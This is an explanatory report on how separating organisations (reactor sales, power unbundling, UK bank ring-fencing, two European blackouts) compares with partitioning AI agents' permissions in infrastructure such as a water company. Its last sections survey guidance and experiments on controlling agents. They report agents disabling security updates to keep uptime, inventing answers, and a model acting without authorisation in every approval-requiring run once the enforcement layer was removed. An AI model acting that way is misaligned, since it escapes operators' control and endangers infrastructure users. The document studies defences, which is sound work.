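In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. For example, if yearly incidents fell by three at the sold reactors and by two at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a fall of one. This method removes any nationwide trend, but it assumes that safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no reactors had been sold.

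Her measures were unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the reactors with new owners, though the estimates were imprecise because such incidents are rare. Hausman (2014) suggested on a London School of Economics blog that the new owners had a stronger financial incentive to avoid incidents. A finished reactor is cheap to run and earns a lot in a competitive market, so an incident that shuts it down loses the owner a lot of money. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less reason to worry about shutdowns. Other researchers had found that output at the sold plants rose by ten percentage points, which fits this account.

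The result has not held up well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. An improvement that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that the sales made plants safer, though neither study found that the sales made them more dangerous.

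The US case is of limited use for judging other boundaries. The sales changed both who owned the reactors and how the owners earned money, so the gain could have come from better incentives rather than separation. Hausman also stressed that her explanation depends on a strong safety regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

Evidence on investment in grids is thinner still. Pollitt called the statistical evidence weak because countries usually unbundle while also privatising companies, opening markets and creating regulators. He found case studies of particular countries compelling and favoured separate ownership. He also discussed a theoretical model that implies the opposite, in which a grid company that belongs to a larger energy group invests more because the group's power stations benefit from a better grid. Pollitt objected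 that the model could not explain why integrated companies in places like PJM allegedly built too little.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Nearly 60 million people live there, and the last customers waited about 17 hours for supply to return, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has different owners from the country's power stations, so the blackout happened under the strictest of the five degrees of separation.

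A panel of 49 experts, led by grid engineers from Austria and Hungary, conducted the official inquiry. The slides that accompanied its final report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the sequence of events. ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators, and the panel included the Spanish and Portuguese operators and regulators, so it wasn't fully independent of the companies involved. The panel also declined to assign liability.

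The blackout began with a rise in voltage. A lightly loaded power line tends to push voltage up. Power stations and devices called shunt reactors can pull it down by absorbing reactive power. When voltage gets too high, a power station disconnects to protect its equipment. If that station was absorbing reactive power, voltage rises further and may make the next station disconnect.

Voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning. The grid also developed oscillations, or repeated swings in power and voltage. Operators calmed them with measures that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed in advance. These measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Spain's shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage further, but staff had to connect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity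 was in use.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants with 355 MW of output disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The sequence took 24 seconds. Automatic systems cut off some customers, which helps when power is short but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

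The panel found that owners of conventional power stations had to match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time. The rule set no response time for voltage changes, and owners that missed the target faced no financial consequence. Some stations diverged from the target, though the panel allowed that they may have had exemptions. Balkan Green Energy News reports that an earlier Spanish government committee had found that some stations produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it.

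Wind and solar plants followed a different rule, which kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant cut its output quickly, it also absorbed less reactive power, and voltage jumped. Many plants also had protection settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Setting a plant to disconnect early protects the owner's equipment but adds risk for everyone else on the grid.

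The divided system also made the investigation harder. WattClarity's *Final Report released* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that plant owners could not supply fault records for some of the early disconnections. The grid operator also could not fully observe parts of the system, and some data was not timestamped accurately enough to put events in order. According to pv magazine, local network companies had no actual production figures for generators below 1 MW, which were mostly rooftop solar panels.

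The panel concluded that generators, local networks and grid operators need stronger coordination. It did not conclude that unbundling caused the blackout, and its findings would not support that claim. The grid operator was itself responsible for the hand-operated shunt reactors. Rooftop panels belong to many households and businesses, so merging utilities would not bring them under one management. An integrated company could also have chosen bad protection settings, though it would have had more reason to find and fix them because it would have owned the plants and been responsible for the problems they caused.

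A European disturbance in 2006 makes it even harder to blame the degree of separation. On 4 November, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. E.ON Netz belonged to a group that also owned power stations, which puts it two steps below Red Eléctrica on the scale. UCTE, the association of continental grid operators at the time, found in its interim report (2006) that the company had relied on experience instead of checking numerically that the grid could survive the loss of another line. The company had also rescheduled the switch-off and told neighbouring operators very late. On one of the lines connecting two companies' grids, each company used different protection settings at its end. Lines began to trip, and the European grid split into three parts.

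Operators made several uncoordinated attempts to reconnect the parts of the grid without knowing the state of the whole, and took 38 minutes to succeed, according to slides by the power engineer Janusz Bialek (2024). These operators ran neighbouring grids, and the boundary between them had existed long before unbundling. Agence Europe's *Piebalgs to propose measures* (2006) reports that the European energy commissioner responded by proposing a formal group of grid operators to draw up common security standards. His proposal was meant to improve how the companies worked together and left the boundary between them in place.

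### Why the interface matters

Two blackouts are too few to rank the degrees of separation, but they do show the limits of changing ownership. Selling a grid to new shareholders removes a reason to mistreat competitors, but it doesn't ensure that a solar farm disconnects at the right voltage or that anyone warns a neighbouring grid operator before a line goes dead. Every degree of separation needs rules, signals or people to do these jobs, and the inquiries into both blackouts found serious faults in how they were done.

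A partition between AI agents would create the same need. Suppose the water company's pump agent isn't allowed to see maintenance tickets, and a crew has opened the casing of pump 3. The agent detects low pressure and starts the pump. The partition that protects the pumps from false tickets has also blocked a true one that could have prevented an injury. The company would need another way to communicate that the pump is under repair, such as a physical lock on the pump or a simple signal limited to "out of service".

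In the earlier calculation, this sort of accident counts towards *C*, the yearly cost of the boundary. The boundary in that example prevented £3 million of harm a year. If confusion at the boundary caused one £200 million accident every fifty years, that alone would cost an average of £4 million a year, and the company would be better off without the boundary.

Someone must also have the authority and a reason to maintain the interface. UKERC reports that the Spanish grid operator had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. After a disturbance in Britain cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour in August 2019, engineers called for closer checks on whether companies contracted to support the grid actually did so. A water company might likewise write a good rule for passing messages between its agents but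 never test whether the pump agent obeys an "out of service" signal.

In one respect, the comparison understates how well partitions can work, because every plant on a grid shares the same voltage and a disturbance can cross any legal boundary. A ticket system and a pump have no such physical link, so if the company removes the data connection between them, a bad ticket has no direct route to the pump. Separate agents in a water company and a power company are closer to the Iberian case, since the pumps run on the power company's electricity whether or not the agents can communicate. During a shortage, the power company's agent might cut supply to a pumping station just as the water company's agent was relying on that station to refill a reservoir. Separating the agents would not prevent this, and the companies would have to agree beforehand which pumps keep their supply.

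## What separation has cost banks and utilities

The organisations on either side of a boundary pay for it every year, but the failure that would justify it may not come for decades. Officials and economists have therefore measured the costs of ring-fencing and unbundling more successfully than the benefits. Their figures often cover different things, so this section divides the costs into four kinds.

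| Kind of cost | At a bank | At a power company |
|---|---|---|
| One-off reorganisation | Creating a new company and moving accounts into it | Selling the power stations |
| Duplicated staff and systems | Two boards and two sets of computers | Two headquarters and two legal teams |
| Lost joint working | Retail deposits can no longer fund loans to large companies | Different managers plan repairs to a power station and to its line |
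| Side effects on others | Small mortgage lenders lose customers | Network customers pay for costs that the company has moved out of generation |

### Set-up and running costs at the banks

The most detailed estimate of what ring-fencing costs comes from HM Treasury's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill* (2013), the law's impact assessment. The Treasury asked the major banks to model their future balance sheets with and without a ring-fence, and to estimate their extra running and set-up costs. It then used their answers to estimate cost ranges for the whole industry.

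| Cost to all the affected banks | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation (one-off) | £500 million | £3 billion |
| Extra capital (per year) | £1.3 billion | £2.6 billion |
| Dearer funding (per year) | £70 million | £890 million |
| Separate administration and systems (per year) | £150 million | £530 million |
| Total per year | £1.5 billion | £4 billion |

The official estimate is therefore largely an industry estimate too. The banks had a reason to overstate the cost, since a high figure might have persuaded Parliament to soften the rules. But the table leaves out some of the cost of lost joint working, such as the business a bank loses when it can't sell investment services to its retail customers as easily. The Independent Commission on Banking had struggled to estimate this loss.

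Extra capital accounts for most of the yearly cost. Suppose a group needs £30 billion of capital as a single bank, but £20 billion for its retail bank and £13 billion for the rest when each must hold its own capital. If shareholders expect a return of 10%, the extra £3 billion costs £300 million a year.

Separate administration and computer systems account for only 10–13% of the total. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2014), which checks the government's impact assessments, reports that the Treasury expected them to cost each bank £30–105 million a year, after an initial reorganisation costing £100–600 million. The Bank of England hopes to reduce this duplication by letting banking groups share more services across the ring-fence. Simplifying the paperwork saves much less. HM Treasury's *Ring-fencing* (2017) estimated that dropping one declaration requirement would save businesses about £8.9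 million a year.

Banks had to do a lot of work to set up the ring-fence. *Will ring-fencing make UK banks safer*, an article from the finance professional body CISI, describes banks transferring customers' sort codes and account numbers between entities and building new processes for decisions about risk. Brandon Davies, a former treasurer of Barclays' retail bank, says in the article that the cost of implementation was high but "much smaller than the cost of additional capital", which agrees with the Treasury's breakdown. He adds that the banks needed to update their technology anyway, so they would have spent part of this money without a ring-fence.

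Some accounts give a higher figure of £4–7 billion, which Retail Banker International reported in 2011 as the commission's own estimate. That figure covers the commission's whole package of reforms, not only the ring-fence.

Skeoch's panel later found that the costs of change and compliance had been broadly in line with official estimates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the top of the official range for reorganisation was six times the bottom, and very different costs would have fallen within it.

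Some of the banks' costs are offset by gains to others in the country. If ring-fencing makes a rescue seem less likely, a big bank pays more to borrow, but its lenders earn more interest and taxpayers carry less risk. The Treasury therefore counted a loss to the economy only where people changed their behaviour, for instance where a company invested less because its bank charged more for loans. It estimated this loss at £0.4–1.9 billion a year for ring-fencing combined with a rule that repays insured depositors before a failed bank's other lenders.

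The Treasury's estimate of the benefit was much larger, at £7.1 billion a year. Officials assumed that the reforms would make financial crises 10% less likely and 15% less severe, and they called the resulting estimate illustrative. At their central cost estimate of £1.1 billion, the reforms would pay for themselves even if they achieved only a sixth of the assumed benefit. But financial conditions since 2019 have been too calm to show whether the reforms achieve even that much.

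### How the fence changes lending

Retail deposits are a cheap source of money for a bank. Households accept low interest because they can withdraw at any time and deposit insurance protects them. HM Treasury cites research showing that from 2010 to 2019 retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from financial markets and institutions. Evidence the Treasury received during its 2026 review suggested the gap could be considerably wider.

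Before the split, a banking group could use its deposits to fund any of its lending. Deposits must now stay inside the ring-fence, which leaves more cheap money for mortgages and none for the investment bank. The main study of the effects is Chavaz and Elliott (2026), *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*. In a blog post about an earlier version, *Separating deposit-taking from investment banking*, they reported that the share of funding from retail deposits rose by about 18 percentage points for assets that can go inside the fence, such as mortgages, and fell by about 45 points for assets outside it.

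Combining these shares with the 70-basis-point gap gives a rough idea of the effect on a loan:

0.18 × 0.70 ≈ 0.13 percentage points cheaper inside the fence, and 0.45 × 0.70 ≈ 0.32 percentage points dearer outside it.

The bank saves about £250 a year funding a £200,000 mortgage but pays about £315,000 a year more to fund a £100 million corporate loan.

Many other things affected lending between 2013 and 2019, while the banks were preparing for the fence. To isolate the fence's effect, Chavaz and Elliott used data on individual UK mortgages and on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one large borrower. They compared banks whose funding the fence would change a lot with banks whose funding it would change little or not at all. They also compared loans of different lengths by the same bank. A five-year loan made in 2016 would still need funding after the split, while a two-year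 loan would not. If the bank had become keener to lend in general, both loans should have become cheaper, whereas the fence should have mainly affected the five-year loan.

They found that the affected banks cut their mortgage rates and lent more to households. Ring-fencing explains about 10% of the fall in mortgage spreads (the margin over a benchmark interest rate) between 2013 and 2019, so it was not the main cause. The same banks reduced their syndicated lending to large companies, including credit lines, which a company can draw on when it needs cash. Most of that reduction affected foreign borrowers, who are less likely to depend on a UK bank.

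The large banks' cheaper mortgages also won customers from smaller lenders that the regime does not cover. In the areas and products where the large banks grew most, smaller banks tended to cut their rates on riskier mortgages, those worth more than 90% of the property's value. Chavaz and Elliott attribute about 30% of the growth in these loans' share of small banks' mortgage lending to this. The reform was intended to make banking safer, but it pushed some smaller banks into riskier lending, an effect that would not appear in any large bank's compliance budget.

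Because Chavaz and Elliott compared loans by the same bank, their study is good evidence about the direction of the effects. It is weaker evidence about whether the effects were harmful overall, because they did not weigh cheaper mortgages against the other effects, and their figures describe how banks prepared for ring-fencing more than how they have behaved since. Bloomberg Law's *U.K. Bank Ring-Fencing Regime Is 'Overly Rigid,' Review Says* (2022) reports that Skeoch's review, by contrast, reached the preliminary conclusion that the rules had not distorted competition in retail banking. Both findings could be correct if the large banks' gains in market share were real but modest.

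*The ring-fencing bonus* (2022) by Erten, Neamţu and Thanassoulis, the money-market study that Vickers cited to MPs, found lower borrowing costs for ring-fenced groups, so part of the extra funding cost may also not have appeared. Lenders saw these groups as safer, and more so when markets were under stress. But the study covers only short-term loans against collateral, and an investment bank also needs longer-term money.

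### Economies of scope in electricity

Economists measure the lost joint working at a utility with economies of scope. Let *C*(*q*₁, *q*₂) be the yearly cost of one company that generates *q*₁ units of electricity and runs a network of size *q*₂. A company with only the power stations would cost *C*(*q*₁, 0), and one with only the network would cost *C*(0, *q*₂). Then

*S* = [*C*(*q*₁, 0) + *C*(0, *q*₂) − *C*(*q*₁, *q*₂)] / *C*(*q*₁, *q*₂).

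If the two companies would cost £60 million and £55 million apart and £100 million as one company, *S* = (60 + 55 − 100) / 100 = 15%. A negative *S* would mean that splitting the company saves money.

Of the lost £15 million, perhaps £10 million pays for a second headquarters and legal team, and the other £5 million is what the single company saved through coordination, for example by overhauling a power station while its power line was under repair. A second headquarters costs much the same whatever the company's size, but coordination saves a larger company more because it has more to coordinate.

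In *Vertical disintegration in the European electricity sector*, Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt (2017) estimated both parts for the split between power stations and the high-voltage grid, using 2000–2010 data from 28 large utilities in 16 European countries. A few very large companies raise the average company size well above the median.

| | Median integrated utility | Average integrated utility |
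|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated per year | 45.5 billion kWh | 117.4 billion kWh |
| Length of grid | 5,500 km | 14,700 km |
| Saving from shared fixed costs | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| Saving that grows with size | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| Total saving | 14.4% | 21.0% |

Gugler and colleagues divided the saving by the cost of the two separate companies rather than the cost of the single one, which makes the percentages smaller. In the example above, their method would give 15/115, or 13%, instead of 15%. Converted to *S*, their totals are about 17% and 27%.

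The savings were larger in countries with more renewable energy, probably because wind and solar output changes with the weather and the rest of the system has to be adjusted to match.

The totals are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 12% of the yearly observations came from companies that ran a grid and no power stations, so the estimate of what a separate grid would cost depends on very few firms. The total for the median utility is also not statistically significant at the usual threshold. However, the part that grows with size is clearly significant for both the median and the average utility.

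Roland Meyer's work on US utilities suggests that the cost of separation depends heavily on where the company is split. Gugler and colleagues summarise Meyer's results in *Economies of scope in electricity supply and the costs of vertical separation* (2012) as follows:

| What the split separates | Lost savings |
|---|---|
| Power stations from the high-voltage grid | About 4% |
| Local networks and retail from power stations and the high-voltage grid | 8–10% |
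| Power stations from all networks | 19–26% |

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Economies of Vertical Integration in U.S. Electricity Supply* (Meyer, 2011), found a similar pattern using a different method. It estimated that separating generation from networks and retail raised costs by 19% on average, while one form of transmission unbundling raised them by less than 2%.

One reason for the difference is risk. When wholesale prices jump, a company that both generates electricity and sells it to households is protected because higher earnings from its power stations help offset the higher cost of power for its retail business. Meyer's (2012) literature review, *Vertical Economies and the Costs of Separating Electricity Supply*, names the loss of this protection as a main source of cost when generation and retail separate. Companies keep this protection when only the grid is split off.

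### What the American divestitures saved

The formula for *S* compares costs before and after a split and assumes that nothing else changed, but governments unbundled utilities to bring about other changes. By 2000, about half of US states had passed laws to open electricity generation to competition, and many utilities in those states sold or transferred their power stations. *The Effects of Vertical Separation and Competition* (Pollitt, Sadeghi and Triebs, 2024) uses data from 138 utilities for 1994–2006, including 29 that gave up at least half of their generating plant by book value.

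Like Hausman in her study of nuclear plants, they used difference-in-differences. They compared the 29 utilities with utilities in states that had not introduced competition, which gives the combined effect of competition and divestiture. To isolate the effect of divestiture, they compared the 29 with utilities that kept their power stations in states that had introduced competition.

They measured each utility's waste as the amount it spent beyond what the best comparable utilities spent. The result depends on what counts as comparable. Suppose one utility serves 1 million customers for $1 billion, a second serves 2 million for $1.6 billion, and a third serves 1.5 million for $1.4 billion. Under the most cautious of the three models, the third utility wastes nothing, because no other utility serves at least as many customers for less money. Another model also allows comparison with a blend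 of real utilities. A company halfway between the first two would serve 1.5 million customers for $1.3 billion, so by this standard the third utility wastes $100 million, or 7% of its spending. The remaining model rates power supply, transmission and local distribution separately and adds up the results.

All three models showed a net saving from competition and divestiture together by 2006. The largest saving was about 8.5% of the divested utilities' total costs, and the smallest was less than a third of that. Divestiture alone saved money in two of the models but cost money in the third, which rated each activity separately.

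That last model also showed large savings in power supply and losses in local distribution. Some of this may reflect accounting changes, because several states had let utilities move fixed costs from generation to their networks, which made the reform look more successful. A study of power stations alone would include the savings but omit the costs that network customers paid.

The size of the saving is still very uncertain. In an earlier version, *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures*, Triebs and Pollitt (2015) put the combined effect anywhere between a loss of $16 million and a gain of $24 billion. They also concluded that separation had usually saved money and had mattered much more than competition. The 2024 version concluded that separation had probably had a cost, but that the gains from competition outweighed it. A gap in the data may explain some of this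 instability. Power stations no longer had to file public accounts after a sale, so both versions used the price utilities paid for electricity as a stand-in for what it cost to produce.

### Why the estimates disagree

In *Cost Assessment of (Un)bundling* (2022), Arocena and Kumbhakar review the evidence on electricity, call it ambiguous and complain of "enormous differences" between estimates. In the studies that Gugler and colleagues list, the estimated savings from integration range from 3% for local utilities in Italy to well over 40% for small ones in Switzerland, and one study gives 42% for the average US utility in 1989.

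Much of this comes from the cost function, the formula that links a company's costs to its output. Economists seldom see the same utility both whole and split, so they choose a formula, fit it to existing companies, and use it to predict the costs of companies that may not exist. In one common type of formula, the saving from coordination grows with the product of the two outputs. In the earlier example, doubling both outputs would then raise the coordination saving from £5 million to £20 million and *S* from 15% to 17%. At ten times the original size, *S* would reach 111%, meaning that a split would more than double the company's costs, which is hard to believe of any real company.

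Something similar may have happened in a well-known 1991 US study by Kaserman and Mayo. The study put the saving at 12% for an average utility and 95% for one about twice as large, according to *Measuring Economies of Horizontal and Vertical Integration* (Arocena, Saal and Coelli, 2009). More flexible formulas can give much smaller numbers. Gugler and colleagues report that Triebs and others found savings of only 4.4% in the United States when they allowed specialised companies to have a different technology from integrated ones.

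Companies also need time to adjust. In the US divestitures, separation alone made matters worse in the first few years under all three models, and the trend then turned upwards. Pollitt and colleagues suggest that the companies were learning to work separately, and warn that studies covering only a few years may mislead. Technology can also lower the cost of a split. Triebs and Pollitt point out that the 42% estimate uses data from long before independent companies had modern computer systems for coordination.

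Studies disagree partly because some count the gains from competition and others don't. Arocena and colleagues estimated *S* at 8.1% for 116 US utilities in 2001. Because generation is only part of a utility's costs, generation costs would have to fall by 11% to make up the loss, according to *Measuring economies of horizontal and vertical integration*. The US divestitures could still have produced a net saving if competition reduced generation costs by more than the split added.

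### Which costs apply to software access

Most of the costs that ring-fencing imposes on banks would not arise when a company divides its agents' access. Capital and funding make up almost nine tenths of the Treasury's yearly estimate, and those costs arise because each half of the bank must absorb its own losses and raise its own money. A water company that keeps one agent away from the pumps and another away from the tickets still has a single balance sheet. Dividing access also would not cause the side effects that Chavaz and Elliott found, which came from moving cheap deposits. It could affect other outsiders, such as a small contractor that would have to run separate agents for each customer.

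Separating AI agents would also require reorganisation and duplication, though probably less of both. Nobody would have to sell a power station or change a customer's account number, but staff would have to list everything each agent can reach, issue new credentials and rebuild any workflow that crosses the boundary. They would then have two agents to test, monitor and update. A second copy of an agent costs far less than a second headquarters, so the fixed costs in the European estimates are a poor guide.

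Of the costs of separation, the loss of joint working has the closest counterpart in AI agents. An integrated utility saves money because the same people know when the power station and the line are both due for repair, and an agent that sees both the tickets and the pumps could save money too. The relevant European figures are therefore the 2.8% and 13.2% for savings that grow with size, although companies and software may differ a lot in how well they coordinate across a boundary. Meyer's results also suggest that a company should choose carefully where to put the boundary, because separating two activities that rarely need to share information might cost very little.

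US utilities gained overall from separation because competition made power cheaper, and those savings outweighed whatever the split cost them. Dividing an agent's permissions creates no new competitor, so the water company would have to recover the entire cost of its partition from the failures it prevented.

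## How AI agents' permissions can be partitioned

A company partitioning its agents' access has to decide where to draw the boundary and how to enforce it. A prompt instruction or physically separate networks can keep an agent away from equipment such as pumps, but anyone who can edit the prompt can delete the instruction in seconds. Security agencies have published advice on drawing such boundaries, and a few researchers have built and tested them.

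### What governments advise

The December 2025 guide to AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners places language models mostly in business systems and predictive models nearer the equipment. The predictive models do narrow jobs. Some controllers at level 1 run a small pre-trained model that flags unusual readings, and a model at level 3 might use the historian's records to forecast when a pump will need maintenance.

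CISA and its partners prefer that the OT network push data out, with no standing connection back in. The water company's historian would send its copy to a staging area between the two networks. There, the company would log the transfer and the office agent would read the data. The exported data needs protection too, because network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for a long time.

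The agencies' advice on involving people depends on whether the AI recommends changes or makes them. They say recommendations should go through the company's existing process for approving equipment changes. If the AI adjusts the controls directly, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to determine when to bring in a person. A water company might let a system vary a pump's speed between 60% and 80% but require an engineer's approval before it goes higher.

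The agencies also want operators to be able to switch any process that uses AI back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch, and staff should stay in practice at running the equipment themselves. Partitioning also depends on this fallback, because a company can cut off a misbehaving agent only if the equipment can run without it.

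Five months later, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies issued their guidance on agents in general, which sorts the risks into five categories. The definitions below follow a press release from the US signals intelligence agency (NSA, 2026), and the examples come from the guidance.

| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access makes a single compromise worse | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not only its user's |
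| Design and configuration | An insecure set-up creates weaknesses | A support agent keeps relying on a permission check from when it started up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in unwanted ways | An agent that must maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Links between agents, tools and data spread failures | One agent invents an answer and the next accepts it as true |
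| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment |

"Structural" here refers to the connections within a system of agents, and structural separation is one way to reduce them. Partitioning permissions also directly reduces privilege risk. It does less to reduce risks from an agent's behaviour, since an agent that can only control pumps can still run them badly.

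The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice would keep agents away from pump controls for now. But the same document recommends requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some operators to use agents for riskier tasks. They also recommend widening an agent's access in stages as evaluations go well, but a structural rule would not allow access to widen past its boundary.

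Both documents are voluntary. The December guide says so, and the later guidance consists of recommendations, with a disclaimer that they are general in nature. More recent US advice is also voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports on guidance for securing the closed environments where developers test their models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten practices for incidents involving rogue agents. Any binding duty to partition agents would have to come from other law.

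Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly list least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents, in a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They add that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched, which matters because partitioning permissions usually turns one agent into several.

### Dividing by system, action, task and time

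The simplest way to partition permissions is by system, as when the water company uses one agent for its tickets and another for its pumps. An inspector can check this separation by listing which systems each credential gives access to.

A company can also separate permission to read from permission to write. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a 2026 tutorial, distinguishes read tools, which fetch or calculate information, from write tools, which change something. Fetching a weather forecast is a read, while sending a control command, updating a schedule and submitting a bid in an electricity market are all writes. An agent with only read tools could see the tickets and the vibration records but could not change the pumps or the repair schedule.

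Dividing permissions by task means setting an agent's access separately for each job. An agent summarising yesterday's tickets gets permission to read tickets and nothing else. If its next job is to compare two pumps, it gets access to the sensor records instead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends also restricting access within each tool, for instance by letting an agent read only certain rows of a database.

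Permissions can also be limited by time. The same work recommends that agents in critical infrastructure get access to control systems only when they need it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. If the pump agent needs its credentials for two hours a week, they are valid about 1.2% of the time. The risk may fall by much less than the hours of access do, because a false ticket can sit in the queue until the agent next has access.

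A company can combine these divisions, for example by letting an agent change only the speed of pump 3, during one repair job, for two hours. But dividing permissions by task or time does not always prevent one job from affecting another. An agent might have permission to read tickets only on Monday and to control pumps only on Tuesday, but if it remembers the tickets, a false one can still influence what it does to the pumps. To rely on these divisions, the company would have to clear the agent's memory between jobs or use a different agent for each.

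### Separate identities and credentials

Separating two agents' permissions does little if the agents share a password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want each agent to have its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. They also want companies to keep a register of approved agents, refuse any agent not on it, and recheck an agent's identity before every privileged action. CISA and its partners add that control system logs should record the AI under a different identity from any person or ordinary machine.

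FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, a set of recommended controls for financial firms, recommends giving agents separate databases with different encryption keys and separate temporary files. It also recommends a matrix listing which types of agent may communicate with which others. For stronger isolation, each agent can run in its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. These controls protect agents from one another, but the company must still decide what each agent may access outside its own machine.

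Giving agents different roles does not by itself divide their access. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes systems in which different agents plan, execute, verify and report. If all four log in with one engineer's account, anyone who takes over the reporting agent can do whatever that engineer can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest orchestrator, reader and actuator roles with clear boundaries between them. At the water company, the reader would hold credentials for the tickets and the actuator those for the pumps. The orchestrator, which coordinates the two, would not need either set of credentials.

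Another question is whose authority an agent uses. At Microsoft, Malik and colleagues link every action to the person who asked for it, the agent that performs it and the circumstances. The agent gets only the permissions that all of these allow:

effective access = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ permissions for the current situation.

Suppose an engineer may read tickets, read sensors and set pump speeds. Her agent may read only tickets and sensors, and its current job covers only pump 3. If the agent can do only what the engineer's permissions, its own permissions and the job all allow, it can read tickets and the sensors on pump 3, but it can't change any pump's speed. This rule also stops a junior employee from using a powerful agent to do something the employee couldn't do directly. It separates ticket access from pump control only if the agent's own permissions exclude one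 of them. An agent that was also allowed to set pump speeds could use both the tickets and the pumps whenever this engineer asked it to.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues for checking permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, instead of granting one broad permission at the start. The two main unsolved problems it identifies are enforcing permissions while the agent runs and limiting the combined effect of the agent's permitted actions. A partition is a simple limit of this latter kind because it rules out certain combinations of actions in advance.

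### Agents that propose and programs that act

An operator can let an agent recommend actions without letting it carry them out. Microsoft's agents propose repairs, but the changes are made by playbooks, which are fixed, tested programs. Microsoft has more than 60 playbooks, all for data-centre networks rather than power or water systems.

Each request passes through five layers of permission, and any layer can refuse it. The right-hand column translates Microsoft's examples to the water company.

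| Layer | Example at Microsoft | Equivalent at the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to an approved group | Only agents that work for the operations team |
| Tool | May use the network map but not the service that connects to devices | May use the sensor database but not the pump controls |
| Function | May look up a device but not change its settings | May read vibration records but not delete them |
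| Parameter | May not use names that mark live systems | Only pumps at the northern station |
| Situation | Only during an incident, for at most ten devices | Only during an open repair job, for at most three pumps |

Most refusals happened at the parameter layer, where an agent had permission to use a function but requested something too broad. This suggests a boundary around whole tools would miss many unwanted requests. Malik and colleagues also report that the system blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and its decisions took 3.2 milliseconds on average.

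Changes to settings must go through a playbook, and any extra access lasts no more than eight hours. Changes to live systems need approval from several people, and an agent may not start that process. This last restriction is fully structural, because it applies however good the agent's record is.

The main result, eight months with no writes that the rules prohibited, is encouraging, but it does not show that every permitted change was wise. The agents are still allowed to write to telemetry, the stream of measurements from the network, and to the tools that staff use to develop software. An agent that altered a measurement could mislead an engineer or program that relied on it. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules, which apply to one agent at a time, do not fully deal with agents that feed information to each other.

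A closer match to critical infrastructure comes from Greece. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for the control room of a transmission grid. It works on a digital twin, a software model of the Greek grid that takes in operating measurements. The language model can choose an analysis and fill in its details, but a separate layer of ordinary software decides whether to run it. That layer enforces four rules:

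- The model may use only tools on an approved list.
- It may take only a limited number of steps.
- Any action with side effects, such as changing the system's state or sending a notification, needs the operator's approval.
- Every number that the operator sees must come from the grid software and not from the language model.

When the operator approves an action, the layer creates a single-use token for one user, session, tool and set of details. The model therefore can't use approval for opening line 14 to open line 15, even if it changes its request later.

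Mylonas and colleagues tested four language models on 118 tasks, three times each, for a total of 1,416 runs. The tasks included twelve kinds of hostile input, some in the operator's requests and others in the measurements the tools returned. All four rules held in every run. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out the action without authorisation in all 45 runs that required approval, and only 39.2% of its answers contained numbers that the grid software supported. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

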